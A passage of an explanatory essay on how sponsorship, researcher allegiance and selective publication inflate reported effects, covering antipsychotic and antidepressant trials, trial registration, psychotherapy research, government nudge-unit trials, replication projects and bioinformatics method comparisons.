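
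## Drug and psychotherapy trials

In the trials of Multisystemic Therapy, the comparison group got the usual services, which no company was trying to sell. When a trial compares two brand-name drugs, each drug has a manufacturer that wants it to do better. If sponsors influence results, trials of the same two drugs should reach opposite conclusions depending on which company paid for them.

Heres, Davis and colleagues found this pattern among the newer drugs for schizophrenia in their 2006 article, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. They collected 42 reports of trials that compared two such drugs directly, 33 of which had company funding. Two doctors read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, with the drugs' names and doses hidden, and judged which drug had done better. They agreed on the winner every time, and in 27 of the 30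 trials (90%) it was the sponsor's drug. If each drug had had an even chance, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 100,000 times.

Trials of the same two drugs sometimes contradict each other, which can't be explained by companies testing only their best drugs, though they may do that. Olanzapine can't be both better and worse than risperidone at relieving the same symptoms, but it could relieve symptoms better and cause more weight gain. Each company could then truthfully report that its own drug did better by choosing a different outcome. Heres and colleagues question the value of a trial about weight gain when the sponsor already knows that the rival drug causes more.

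### The rival drug's dose

A sponsor also chooses how much of the rival drug patients get. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems, such as stiffness, without relieving symptoms more. Trials by its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg. Competitors consistently used higher doses. Several allowed up to 12 mg, and one ruled out the 4 mg dose that experts had come to recommend.

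Some trials gave other drugs at too low a dose. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. In some trials with patients who had not responded to other drugs, the average dose of clozapine was below 400 mg, although such patients had done well on 600 or even 900 mg. Short trials favor olanzapine over risperidone because doctors can start olanzapine at full strength but have to build up the dose of risperidone gradually.

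Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when researchers tested some of the newer drugs against it, so some patients had probably already tried it without success. Including these patients would make risperidone look worse, but the researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded them.

Sponsors can also choose how to analyze the data. Some trials set out to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, and in two of these the threshold was just over 60% of the old drug's effect. If the old drug lowered a symptom score by 20 points, the new one could pass if the confidence interval for its effect stayed above about 12. Researchers must also decide whether to use each dropout's last recorded score or count only the patients who stayed. Heres and colleagues suspected that some reports featured whichever analysis suited the sponsor.

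Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative. The two authors who looked for these problems knew who had sponsored each trial, most of the problems were subtle, and nobody had rerun a trial with the dose corrected. Heres and colleagues also credit companies with running trials well, often better than independent researchers do. The nine trials without company funding had 9 to 113 patients per group, so some were much too small to support a conclusion.

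A later synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants and gives some support to Heres and colleagues' worry about doses. Clozapine beat risperidone only at doses above 400 mg a day, which many patients in the trials they criticised never reached. Olanzapine relieved symptoms better than risperidone and quetiapine did, and risperidone did better than quetiapine, so the last claim in the 2006 title, that quetiapine beats olanzapine, was wrong, at least for symptoms.

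Doses can be disputed even in publicly funded trials. In CATIE, a large trial paid for by the US government, olanzapine had the lowest dropout rate, and some psychiatrists attributed this to its dose. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that patients on olanzapine averaged about 20 mg a day, which is generally considered equivalent to 160 mg of ziprasidone, but patients on ziprasidone averaged only 113 mg. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the company that makes the competing drug to propose its dose, since that company knows the drug best and has a strong interest in it doing well.

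### What standard quality checks miss

The antipsychotic trials involve only one area of medicine. The standard review of the wider evidence, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, latest edition 2017), covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Its main results are risk ratios. A risk ratio is how often something happens in one group divided by how often it happens in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

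| | Risk ratio, industry against other studies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored studies would. It measures how often studies favour a product, not how large the effects are, so it can't be compared with the 1.7 that Wolf and colleagues found in schools. Nineteen of the papers reported on effect sizes, but too inconsistently for the reviewers to combine them. The reviewers describe the results on harms as similar in sponsored and independent studies, but the confidence interval is so wide that sponsored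 studies could easily be much more favourable or much less.

By the usual standards, the sponsored studies were at least as good as the others. They were better at blinding, which means hiding from patients, doctors or assessors which treatment each patient gets. The reviewers found no difference in how studies produced the random sequence, concealed it from the people enrolling patients, followed patients up or reported their planned outcomes.

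These checks can catch mistakes in carrying out a trial, but a sponsor can gain an advantage before it begins. Suppose a company gives half the patients its own drug at the best dose and the other half a rival drug at double its best dose. If the company assigns patients randomly, keeps everyone blind and reports every outcome, the trial will pass all the standard checks, but the rival will still look worse than it is. Reviewers also can't apply the checks to a trial they can't find, such as one the company never published. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the possible sources of bias that the reviewers considered, including the framing of the question and "spin" in the conclusions.

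The review's efficacy findings do not prove that industry funding biases results, because the sponsored and independent studies often tested different products. If companies fund the more promising drugs, their trials will succeed more often even without bias. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of such bias, which is too strong for these findings. The lower agreement between results and conclusions in sponsored studies is harder to explain without bias, because that measure compares each study's conclusions with its own results.

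*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal experiments showed larger benefits from statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, when the studies were independent. Yet the industry studies more often drew conclusions favourable to the drug (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 independent studies). One possible reason for the smaller industry effects is that a company wants accurate results when deciding whether to pay for human trials.

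### The same two drugs with different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same pair of drugs with different funders, to avoid confusing the effect of funding with differences between products. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

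Some of the comparisons are with a placebo. The table shows the share of patients who responded to the antidepressant paroxetine, meaning their depression score fell by at least half.

| | Paroxetine | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials sponsored by paroxetine's maker | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Other trials | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The sponsorship effect in this case is 14 points, which is the difference between drug and placebo in the sponsored trials minus the same difference in the other trials. Patients in the sponsored trials were more likely to improve even on a placebo, so comparing 47% with 25% directly would have overstated the effect of sponsorship.

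Oostrom extended this comparison to 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. On average, a drug tested against the same alternative did 0.17 SD better when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when it was not. The average advantage of a drug in the sample was 0.35 SD, so she describes a drug as 49% more effective when sponsored.

Neither number can be compared with the results for schools. Oostrom's SD measures variation in results between groups of patients, whereas the SD in a school trial measures variation between individual pupils. The 0.35 is also an average over both sponsored and unsponsored groups, including each comparison's baseline group, whose advantage is zero by definition, so the 49% doesn't measure how much effects shrink.

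Oostrom's data make it possible to check whether timing explains the sponsorship effect, which was not possible with the school programmes. A drug's early trials may look good partly by luck, and sponsored trials tend to come earlier. When Oostrom adjusted for how long the drug had been approved, the sponsorship effect fell from 0.17 to 0.135, so timing might explain about a fifth of it. The effect also fell to 0.10 when larger trials got more weight.

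The gap was widest, at 0.25, when Oostrom compared only trials with different industry sponsors. It was 0.16 when she compared industry trials with unsponsored ones. One would expect this if each company favours its own drug, because two rivals would bias the results in opposite directions, while a university would not bias them either way.

For antipsychotics alone, the effect was 0.09 and not statistically significant, which seems to conflict with the 90% that Heres and colleagues reported. But the 95% interval, about −0.03 to 0.21, easily includes the overall average. Oostrom also used only symptom scores, whereas the doctors who read the abstracts judged each drug's overall performance, including its side effects and the authors' wording.

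### Trials that nobody published

Oostrom found little sign that trial design explained why sponsors' drugs did better. Trials of the same pair of drugs were similar in length, size, dosage and severity of illness, whoever paid for them. The differences she could measure accounted for about 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still matter a good deal. She had no data on some features, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

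Unpublished trials explain more. Oostrom had results for 77 of them, mostly because earlier reviewers had obtained them from regulators and companies. Among the sponsored groups, a result one standard deviation better was about 15 percentage points more likely to be published. Among the unsponsored groups, the difference was only three points and not significant. This is good evidence that companies hold back their failures. Wolf and colleagues suspected education developers of doing the same but didn't have the evidence to show it.

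How much of the sponsorship effect non-publication explains depends on how many trials went unpublished. Adding the 77 known unpublished trials reduces the effect by 20%. Many others must be missing, because only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, roughly one in four, had results in Oostrom's data. The reduction is about 50% if each known unpublished trial represents four like it, and about 90% if every trial in the sample, published or not, is one of four.

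Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the sponsorship effect, but only the 20% estimate comes from results that anyone has seen. The 90% estimate counts each of the 77 known unpublished trials 19 times, so it depends heavily on the missing trials being like them. Some of the missing trials may never have been finished, and others may have been ordinary. Unpublished trials seem to explain a substantial part of the effect, and possibly most of it.

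Researchers can also leave out individual results from trials they do publish. The James Lind Library describes a study that compared 274 trial protocols submitted to a Danish ethics committee with the later reports. Statistically significant outcomes were more likely to appear in full, but significant harms were less likely to appear. The investigators denied suppressing anything.

### Registering trials in advance

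Registration is meant to stop both kinds of omission. Before enrolling patients, researchers enter the trial in a public register and state its main outcome, so others can notice if the trial goes unpublished or the outcome changes. Leading medical journals began requiring this in 2005 as a condition of publication.

In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect fell 70%, from 0.22 SD in trials published before the change to about 0.07 SD in those published afterwards. It was roughly zero among registered trials, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level, and only 12% of her sample was registered.

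This is encouraging, but it isn't clear how registration would have caused the fall. Three quarters of the registered antidepressant trials in Oostrom's data still had no results, so registration had not made all the failures public. She also used the same standard outcomes for every trial, which already limited how much researchers could gain by switching outcomes. In addition, a 2007 US law required many trials to report their results, and attitudes to openness were changing at the same time. Oostrom acknowledges that she can't separate these influences.

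*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found an even sharper change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

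Unpublished failures are an unlikely explanation, because the institute's large trials nearly always get published. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers used to choose their main outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, so researchers might have claimed success in nearly half of them if they had been free to choose the main outcome this way.

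Other things besides registration changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, much as better reading lessons reduced the measured effect of PALS. The institute also became more directly involved in running the trials. Because registration and the date of publication coincide exactly, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at the time. Kaplan and Irvin say that they have not shown cause and effect.

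Many of the earlier trials on their list measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is easier to improve than survival, so the later trials may have found a benefit less often because their outcomes were harder to improve. A rough count suggests that this isn't the main reason. Among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke, seven of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

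The start dates give less support to the case for registration. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before the public register opened in 2000, so registration can't have changed how they were designed, though it could still have stopped researchers from changing the outcome measure at the end.

These heart trials also don't test whether sponsorship affects results. The government paid for most of the work, and companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, nearly all of which found no benefit.

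Registration hasn't made success rare for companies in more recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that the results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials (92%) paid for entirely by industry, and in 85 of 106 (80%) that also had other funding. We can't tell from these figures whether the sponsorship gap has narrowed, because every trial in the comparison had some company money and doctors probably cite successful trials more often. A company may also wait until it has good reason to expect success before paying for a large trial.

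Null results are common in some fields where registration is now routine. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* examined 35 fertility trials published in four leading medical journals between 2010 and 2025, and 25 found no significant effect on the main outcome. The share of null results rose from 60% in the first six years to 75% in the last five, but the 60% comes from only five trials.

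### Belief in a therapy

A psychologist who invents a therapy usually has no patent to protect, but may have spent a career developing and defending it. A researcher's belief in the method under test, called researcher allegiance, can affect a trial in many of the same ways as a financial interest, for instance if the researcher assigns less experienced therapists to the rival therapy. Blinding is also harder than in a drug trial, because therapists know which therapy they are giving.

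Reviewers can't observe a researcher's belief in a therapy, so they infer it from what the researcher has done. National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance* describes a review that counted researchers as allied to a therapy if they had developed it, trained or supervised the therapists, or advocated it. If this was unclear, the reviewers checked whether the researcher had previously published a study showing that the therapy worked. That last check makes cause and effect hard to separate, because the earlier result may be the reason the researcher believes in the therapy.

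Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and results. Squared, that corresponds to about 7% of the variation in results. A more famous estimate, from Luborsky and colleagues in 1999, was far higher. They reported that allegiance explained 69% of the variation in outcomes between competing therapies, according to Winter (2010), in *allegiance revisited*.

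Research on allegiance may itself be biased by allegiance. Munder and colleagues found that the correlation between researchers' allegiance and treatment outcomes varied with whether the meta-analysts favoured the idea that allegiance biases results.

Sceptics reply that researchers may come to prefer a therapy because it really is better, in which case their later trials are correct to find that it wins. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested this using 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. They took these versions to be equally effective. If allegiance only reflected real differences, it should not have predicted the results, but it explained 12% of the variation in them.

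The 12% is a smaller effect than it sounds, because the results of these comparisons didn't vary much. The test also assumes that the therapies were equally good. If one version was slightly better and more researchers favoured it, some of the 12% could reflect that real difference instead of bias. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, which covered 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, found a stronger link between allegiance and results where the studies were of lower quality. That pattern fits bias better, since a real advantage should not depend on weak methods.

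*Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?* (Zimmerman and Marcus, 2024) matched studies in pairs, an approach closer to Oostrom's. According to *ALLEGIANCE ASSOCIATION OR BIAS?*, a dissertation reporting the same work, the results suggested bias in 10 of 19 pairs, and in five of the seven closest matches. Real differences between the therapies better explained the results in a minority of pairs. With so few close matches, the share of cases due to bias is very uncertain, but both explanations seem to be right some of the time.

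Researchers with opposing loyalties can also run a trial together. *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) reports such a trial of three treatments for binge eating: interpersonal psychotherapy, a guided self-help version of cognitive behaviour therapy, and behavioural weight loss. Investigators at different sites had different allegiances, but the treatments' relative performance did not differ significantly between sites.

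This finding suggests that advocates of rival therapies can get similar results when they agree on the methods beforehand and each therapy has someone on the team who wants it done properly. The rival therapy then gets much the same protection as a rival drug would if its own manufacturer set the dose. Allegiance may still have had some effect, because a single trial can easily miss a modest difference between sites.

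## Nudges in academic papers and in government trials

Oostrom could find only some of the unpublished drug trials and had to estimate how much the rest would matter. Two teams that ran nudge trials for American governments kept the results of every trial, so their unpublished results don't have to be estimated.

Those trials tested nudges, which change how a choice is presented so that more people pick a particular option, without forbidding the others or changing their cost much. One example is a simpler, more personal email reminding members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. Another is a postcard from a city urging residents to bring their homes up to code.

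The Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) works with US federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mainly with cities. Both "nudge units" started in 2015 and record every result internally, good or bad. By July 2019 they had run 165 trials, and 87% of the results had never appeared in a working paper or a journal.

Government nudge units design the nudges they test and presumably want them to work, so their trials are developer studies, like those of academics who test their own ideas. The difference is that a unit's disappointing results stay on record.

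### An effect one sixth the size

In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 of the units' trials with 26 from academic journals. They took the academic trials from two earlier reviews instead of choosing their own. They kept only randomised trials with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated, so that they could measure every effect in percentage points.

They also left out trials that changed the default, which is what happens if a person does nothing. Defaults can have large effects. Beshears and Kosowsky found in *Nudging* that nudges which automate part of a decision have effects 0.19 SD larger than other nudges.

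| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | 505,337 | 23.5 million |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect, in percentage points | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Median effect, in percentage points | 4.1 | 0.5 |

The average effect is 84% smaller in the units' trials, but that figure depends on the scale. Relative to take-up without the nudge, the academic nudges produced a 33% increase and the units' nudges an 8% increase, a drop of 76%. DellaVigna and Linos also compared the effects in log odds, a scale on which the same percentage-point gain counts for more when few people act without the nudge. On that scale the averages were 0.50 and 0.27, a drop of 46%, and the standard errors (0.11 and 0.07) are large enough that chance could just about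 explain the difference.

### Dividing up the gap

DellaVigna and Linos compared the most significant result from each academic trial with the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors from zero. Nine results were within one standard error above the threshold, and only two were within one standard error below it. The nudge units' trials showed no such imbalance. Effects were also larger in smaller academic trials, but not in the units' smaller trials.

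From patterns like these, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that an academic trial without a significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as one with. Researchers may never write such trials up, or journals may reject them. Without this selection, the academic average would have been 3.9 points instead of 8.7. Selective publication would account for 4.8 points of the 7.3-point gap, or 66%. In a version of the model that also allowed for differences between the nudges, selective publication explained 77% of the gap and the differences about 20%. The paper's summary figure for selective publication is "about 70 percent".

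The 66% estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 26 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 15% to more than the whole gap. The nudges also differed considerably. Researchers delivered 28% of the academic nudges in person, which the units almost never did, and academics were more likely to work on environmental behaviour, where effects were large. When DellaVigna and Linos adjusted only for such characteristics, the gap fell from 7.3 points to 2.4, also by about two thirds. The two explanations overlap because trials of in-person nudges tend to be small, and selection distorts small trials most.

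Statistical power, the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size, comes into the story in the same way. For an 80% chance of detection, the typical academic nudge had to raise take-up by 6.3 points, against 0.8 for the typical unit nudge. Low power does no harm to an average if every result comes out, as DellaVigna and Linos showed by simulating the units' trials under different conditions:

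| | Average published effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Large samples, everything published | 1.40 |
| Small samples, everything published | 1.39 |
| Large samples, selective publication | 2.43 |
| Small samples, selective publication | 3.35 |

In the 24 OES trials that involved university faculty, the average effect was 0.98 points, almost the same as the 1.02 for OES as a whole. This gives little support to the idea that nudges have larger effects in academic papers because academics deliver them better, which is the counterpart of the "high fidelity" argument in crime prevention.

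Sixteen of the units' trials became academic papers, and their average effect was 0.97 points, slightly below the average for all the units' trials. This fits less well with selective publication, because if publication favoured large effects, their average should be higher. But most of the units' trials were so large that even a small effect could be statistically significant, and 16 trials are not many.

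Published averages also shape what researchers expect. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict their findings, the median academic guessed 4.0 points for the units' trials and the median practitioner guessed 1.95. A researcher who expects a large effect will settle for a small trial, and selection exaggerates effects most in small trials.

### Bananas and other objections

In *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) sorted the academic nudges by effect size and began reading with the largest. The three largest effects came from one study in a Swedish supermarket, where a researcher posing as an employee told shoppers about organic bananas. One message, that the organic bananas cost no more than competing brands, apparently raised their share of banana sales from 25% to 76%. The study compared these sales with the previous week's,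 without random assignment.

The fourth largest effect came from a study by Brian Wansink, who left Cornell after the university found that he had committed misconduct, including data falsification. The seventh came from a study in school cafeterias that combined a nudge with a professional chef and did not account for differences that existed between the schools before the study began. The reported effect was 27 points, but it should have been about 5.

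In *Response to "Meaningless Means #2"*, DellaVigna and Linos largely accepted this, though they were less sure about excluding the Wansink paper, which had not been retracted. They rechecked the top half of the effects and found one more doubtful study. Without the three disputed cases, the academic average fell to 6.4 points, still more than four times the units' average.

They did not recalculate the 70% without the invalid results, and it's hard to say whether it would rise or fall. In their model, about 14% of academic trials belong to a group with an average effect of 19 points. This group contributes about 2.7 of the 3.9 points that remain after the correction for selective publication. Since the invalid results were among the very largest, removing them would probably lower both the corrected and uncorrected averages.

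The second complaint on Data Colada is that an average over such different things has no clear meaning. The "environment" category mixed the bananas with stickers refusing junk mail and carbon offsets for economists flying to a conference. DellaVigna and Linos replied that they wanted to describe the literature as researchers read it. The units' trials are also much more alike, since nearly all changed a message from a government to its citizens.

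A low average can also mislead a city choosing a particular letter or postcard. Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected another collection of nudge studies for publication bias, found an average effect of 0.04 SD, and said in their title that there was no evidence for nudging. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the true effects in such models vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. If they follow a bell curve, roughly a third of nudges have effects above 0.20 SD.

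Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, offer a rival explanation for part of the gap. They collected 123 trials, many of them the same ones, and found that academics' effects were 5.7 points larger than government agencies'. Effects were smaller where few people would have acted anyway, and larger where the researchers counted the outcome narrowly. These differences helped explain the gap even after they adjusted for publication bias.

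In a trial at UCLA Health, a Californian hospital system, the measured effect of vaccination reminders depended heavily on where and when vaccinations were counted. Within four weeks, reminders raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points. Across California, they raised vaccinations by only 1.0 point over the same period, because some people had merely switched clinics. After eight weeks, the statewide effect was 0.05 of a point and no longer significant, because many of the others had only gotten vaccinated sooner. An outside team that used the state's vaccination records might have concluded that the hospital's result had failed to replicate.

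### How selection inflates an honest estimate

Selective publication can produce a large drop by itself. Suppose a school programme's true effect is to raise scores by 0.10 SD, and 1,000 honest teams each test it on 400 pupils, giving a standard error of 0.10. The teams' estimates would form a bell curve with an average of 0.10, and about two thirds of them would fall between 0 and 0.20.

If journals publish only estimates more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, the cutoff here is 0.196. A team's estimate passes the cutoff only if chance puts it more than 0.096, or 0.96 standard errors, above the true effect. About 17% of a bell curve lies that far above the middle, so about 170 teams publish.

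Every one of those 170 estimates is above 0.196, and some are far above it. A standard formula for bell curves gives their average:

mean published estimate = true effect + standard error × (height of the curve at the cut-off / share of the curve beyond it)

A standard bell curve, which has an SD of 1, has a height of 0.252 at 0.96, and 0.169 of its area lies beyond that point. The ratio of the height to that area is 1.49, so the mean published estimate is 0.10 + 0.10 × 1.49, or about 0.25.

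An outside team then repeats one of the published trials and reports whatever it finds. On average it will find 0.10, a shrinkage of 60%. The programme, the pupils and the test haven't changed, and nobody has done anything improper. The lucky teams couldn't have known that chance had raised their results.

With about 4,400 pupils, the standard error is 0.03 and the threshold for publication drops to about 0.06. That is well below the true effect of 0.10, so 92% of the teams clear it and only the lowest 8% of estimates go unpublished. The ratio in the formula falls to 0.17, so the mean published estimate is 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.17, or about 0.105.

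| Pupils in each trial | Standard error | Share of trials published | Mean published estimate | Shrinkage in an unbiased repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 7% | 0.48 | 79% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 17% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 52% | 0.14 | 28% |
| 4,400 | 0.03 | 92% | 0.105 | 5% |

Real journals are less strict than this. If trials without a significant result had one chance in ten of publication, as DellaVigna and Linos estimate for nudges, the 400-pupil trials would have a published average of 0.19 and a shrinkage of 47%. A strong programme also suffers much less. If the true effect were 0.40, nearly every 400-pupil trial would clear the line, and the shrinkage would be about 1%. (A company that tries several versions of an AI model and reports only the best score inflates it in a similar way.)

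### Small trials in poorer countries

If selection is at work, small trials should report larger effects than big ones. Evans and Yuan (2022), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, collected 234 studies from low- and middle-income countries, including 96 randomised trials that measured reading or maths. The average effect was 0.27 SD in the smallest quarter of trials (732 pupils or fewer), 0.18 and 0.11 in the next two quarters, and 0.10 in the largest (more than 4,974 pupils). The median was 0.23 in the smallest trials and 0.06 in the largest. Effects on enrolment, attendance and dropout followed the same pattern.

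These averages are remarkably close to the ones in the table, but partly by luck. Many education trials assign whole schools, which makes their standard errors larger than if they had assigned the same number of pupils individually. The estimates from small trials also can't have been strictly filtered for significance. A trial with 732 pupils has a standard error of about 0.07 before any adjustment for earlier scores, so it needs an effect of roughly 0.145 to be significant. About 40% of the estimates from the smallest trials were no higher than 0.15, and many of those must have been non-significant. Some may have been published alongside a significant result from the same trial.

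Evans and Yuan partly checked for publication bias by comparing journal articles with working papers and other reports. The median effects from randomised trials were 0.09 in journals and 0.11 elsewhere, so there is no sign that journals favour large effects, though the check can't detect trials that nobody wrote up. The result is consistent with their other suggestion, that a pilot in a few schools is easier to deliver well than a programme across a whole region. In that case the larger effects in small trials would be real, but a ministry still shouldn't expect them nationwide.

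### When outsiders repeat published studies

Large replication projects show what happens when someone repeats a particular study, which comparing small trials with large ones doesn't. The biggest recent one is part of SCORE, a programme that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance.

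About half of the papers (49%) held up, meaning the repeat found a significant result in the same direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats, a drop of 58%. Tyner and colleagues also give a reduction of 82%, but that is for the squared correlation, and squaring makes any drop look bigger. For correlations this small, the 58% drop is the one to compare with a shrinkage in effect size.

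Earlier replication projects, including the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), had similar results. Tyner and colleagues note that across these projects, replications found effects about half as large as the originals on average.

Findings in education did better than most in the SCORE project. Their median correlation fell from 0.15 to 0.11, while in psychology it fell from 0.29 to 0.11. But only 13 of the papers were about education. Most of the education repeats also used existing data instead of new data, and effects shrank less in such repeats across all disciplines.

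Tyner and colleagues expected some decline because they chose only positive findings to repeat. If every original study had the median sample of 206 people and a true correlation of 0.10, and journals published only the significant results, the published average would be about 0.18. Selection would then account for roughly half of the drop from 0.25 to 0.10. This estimate is rough because real studies vary in size and true effect. Something else probably contributed too, such as flexible analysis in the original studies or repeats that missed an important condition.

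### The drop to expect without a developer

Most of the researchers whose work SCORE tested presumably had no product to sell, yet the effects they reported shrank by more than the 41% that Wolf and colleagues found in school programmes. The 41% gap is therefore weak evidence that developers do anything other researchers don't.

Selection alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose a programme's true effect is 0.10, and developers test it in trials of about 950 pupils each and release only significant results. Their average published effect will be 0.17. If independent teams publish everything, their average will be 0.10, and the ratio will be the 1.7 that Wolf and colleagues reported. This would still be a real developer effect, because the developers chose to hold back the nonsignificant results. But an outside analyst who saw only the published trials would find nothing wrong with them,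 so the remedy would be a complete record of trials, like the nudge units'.

A gap can also appear when developers and independent teams follow the same publication rule. If both publish only significant results, but the developers' trials have 400 pupils and the independent ones 1,600, the published averages will be 0.25 and 0.14, a shrinkage of 44% caused entirely by trial size. Wolf and colleagues adjusted for sample size, which should remove much of this problem from their figure, but a simple comparison of one developer's trial with one later trial makes no such adjustment.

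The standard error of the original trial is therefore the first thing to check before blaming a developer for a shrunken effect. If a developer reported 0.25 from 400 pupils and outsiders later find 0.10, selection alone can explain the drop. If the developer's trial had 4,400 pupils instead, its estimate would be five standard errors above the outsiders' figure. A gap that large almost never arises by chance, so the test, the comparison group, the delivery or the analysis must have differed.

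## Software and AI benchmark scores rerun by outsiders

Developers and outsiders often get different results when they test the same software, even though software tests are easier to repeat than school trials. Repeating a school trial takes new pupils, new teachers and usually another year, whereas anyone with the program and the data can rerun a software test, sometimes in an afternoon. The result also doesn't depend on how well teachers deliver the program, and the program it is compared with stays the same unless somebody rewrites it.

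### Methods judged by their authors

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examined methods for processing data on DNA methylation, the chemical tags that cells attach to their DNA. A chip measures these tags at about 450,000 places. Researchers then have to remove differences that come from the equipment rather than the patient, and dozens of methods exist for this.

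Researchers who introduce a new method B usually compare it with an older method A. Later, someone else introduces a method C and compares it with both. These later researchers want C to win, but they have no obvious reason to care whether B beats A. Buchka and colleagues therefore compared how A and B ranked in the paper that introduced B with how they ranked in later papers by other people. Since the two methods are the same each time, general progress in the field can't explain a difference.

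| How often the newer method did better | Paper introducing it | Later papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each paper once | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| Counting each comparison within a paper | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

If new methods were no better than old ones, they would win 50% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. By either count, about two thirds of their lead over 50% disappears when outsiders make the comparison. The remaining third suggests that newer methods are somewhat better.

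Buchka and colleagues counted wins without measuring their size, so their result doesn't show that effect sizes shrank by two thirds. They also did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced a method. Selection inflation probably explains some of the gap too, since a researcher whose new method loses to the old one may never write the paper.

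### How to make a poor method look good

Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010), in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, deliberately produced this kind of gap. They tried to predict a patient's disease from the activity of thousands of genes, using a database that records which genes work together. The idea sounded promising but did not reduce the error rate, and they then showed how an ambitious researcher could have published it anyway.

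They had four sets of patient data. The clearest example is the smallest, from 22 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia.

The researcher first has to choose how to select genes and how many to keep. Three selection methods and four gene counts make 12 settings, all of them defensible. The method's average error rate across the 12 is 22.3%, but in the best setting it is 15.9%. The researcher can then make small changes to the method itself, such as how it handles genes that belong to several groups. Jelizarow and colleagues tried ten variants, and the best had an error rate of 12.9%.

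The researcher also chooses which existing methods to compare against. The winning variant's error rate was 26.9 percentage points lower than that of the weakest of five existing methods, but only 1.7 points lower than that of the strongest. Finally, the researcher can leave out the other three datasets, on which the new method's advantage was mostly much smaller and an existing method sometimes did better.

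| Version of the method | Error rate on the leukaemia data |
|---|---|
| Original method, average of 12 settings | 22.3% |
| Original method, best setting | 15.9% |
| Best of the variants, in that setting | 12.9% |
| Versions chosen on the other three datasets, average | 22.5% |

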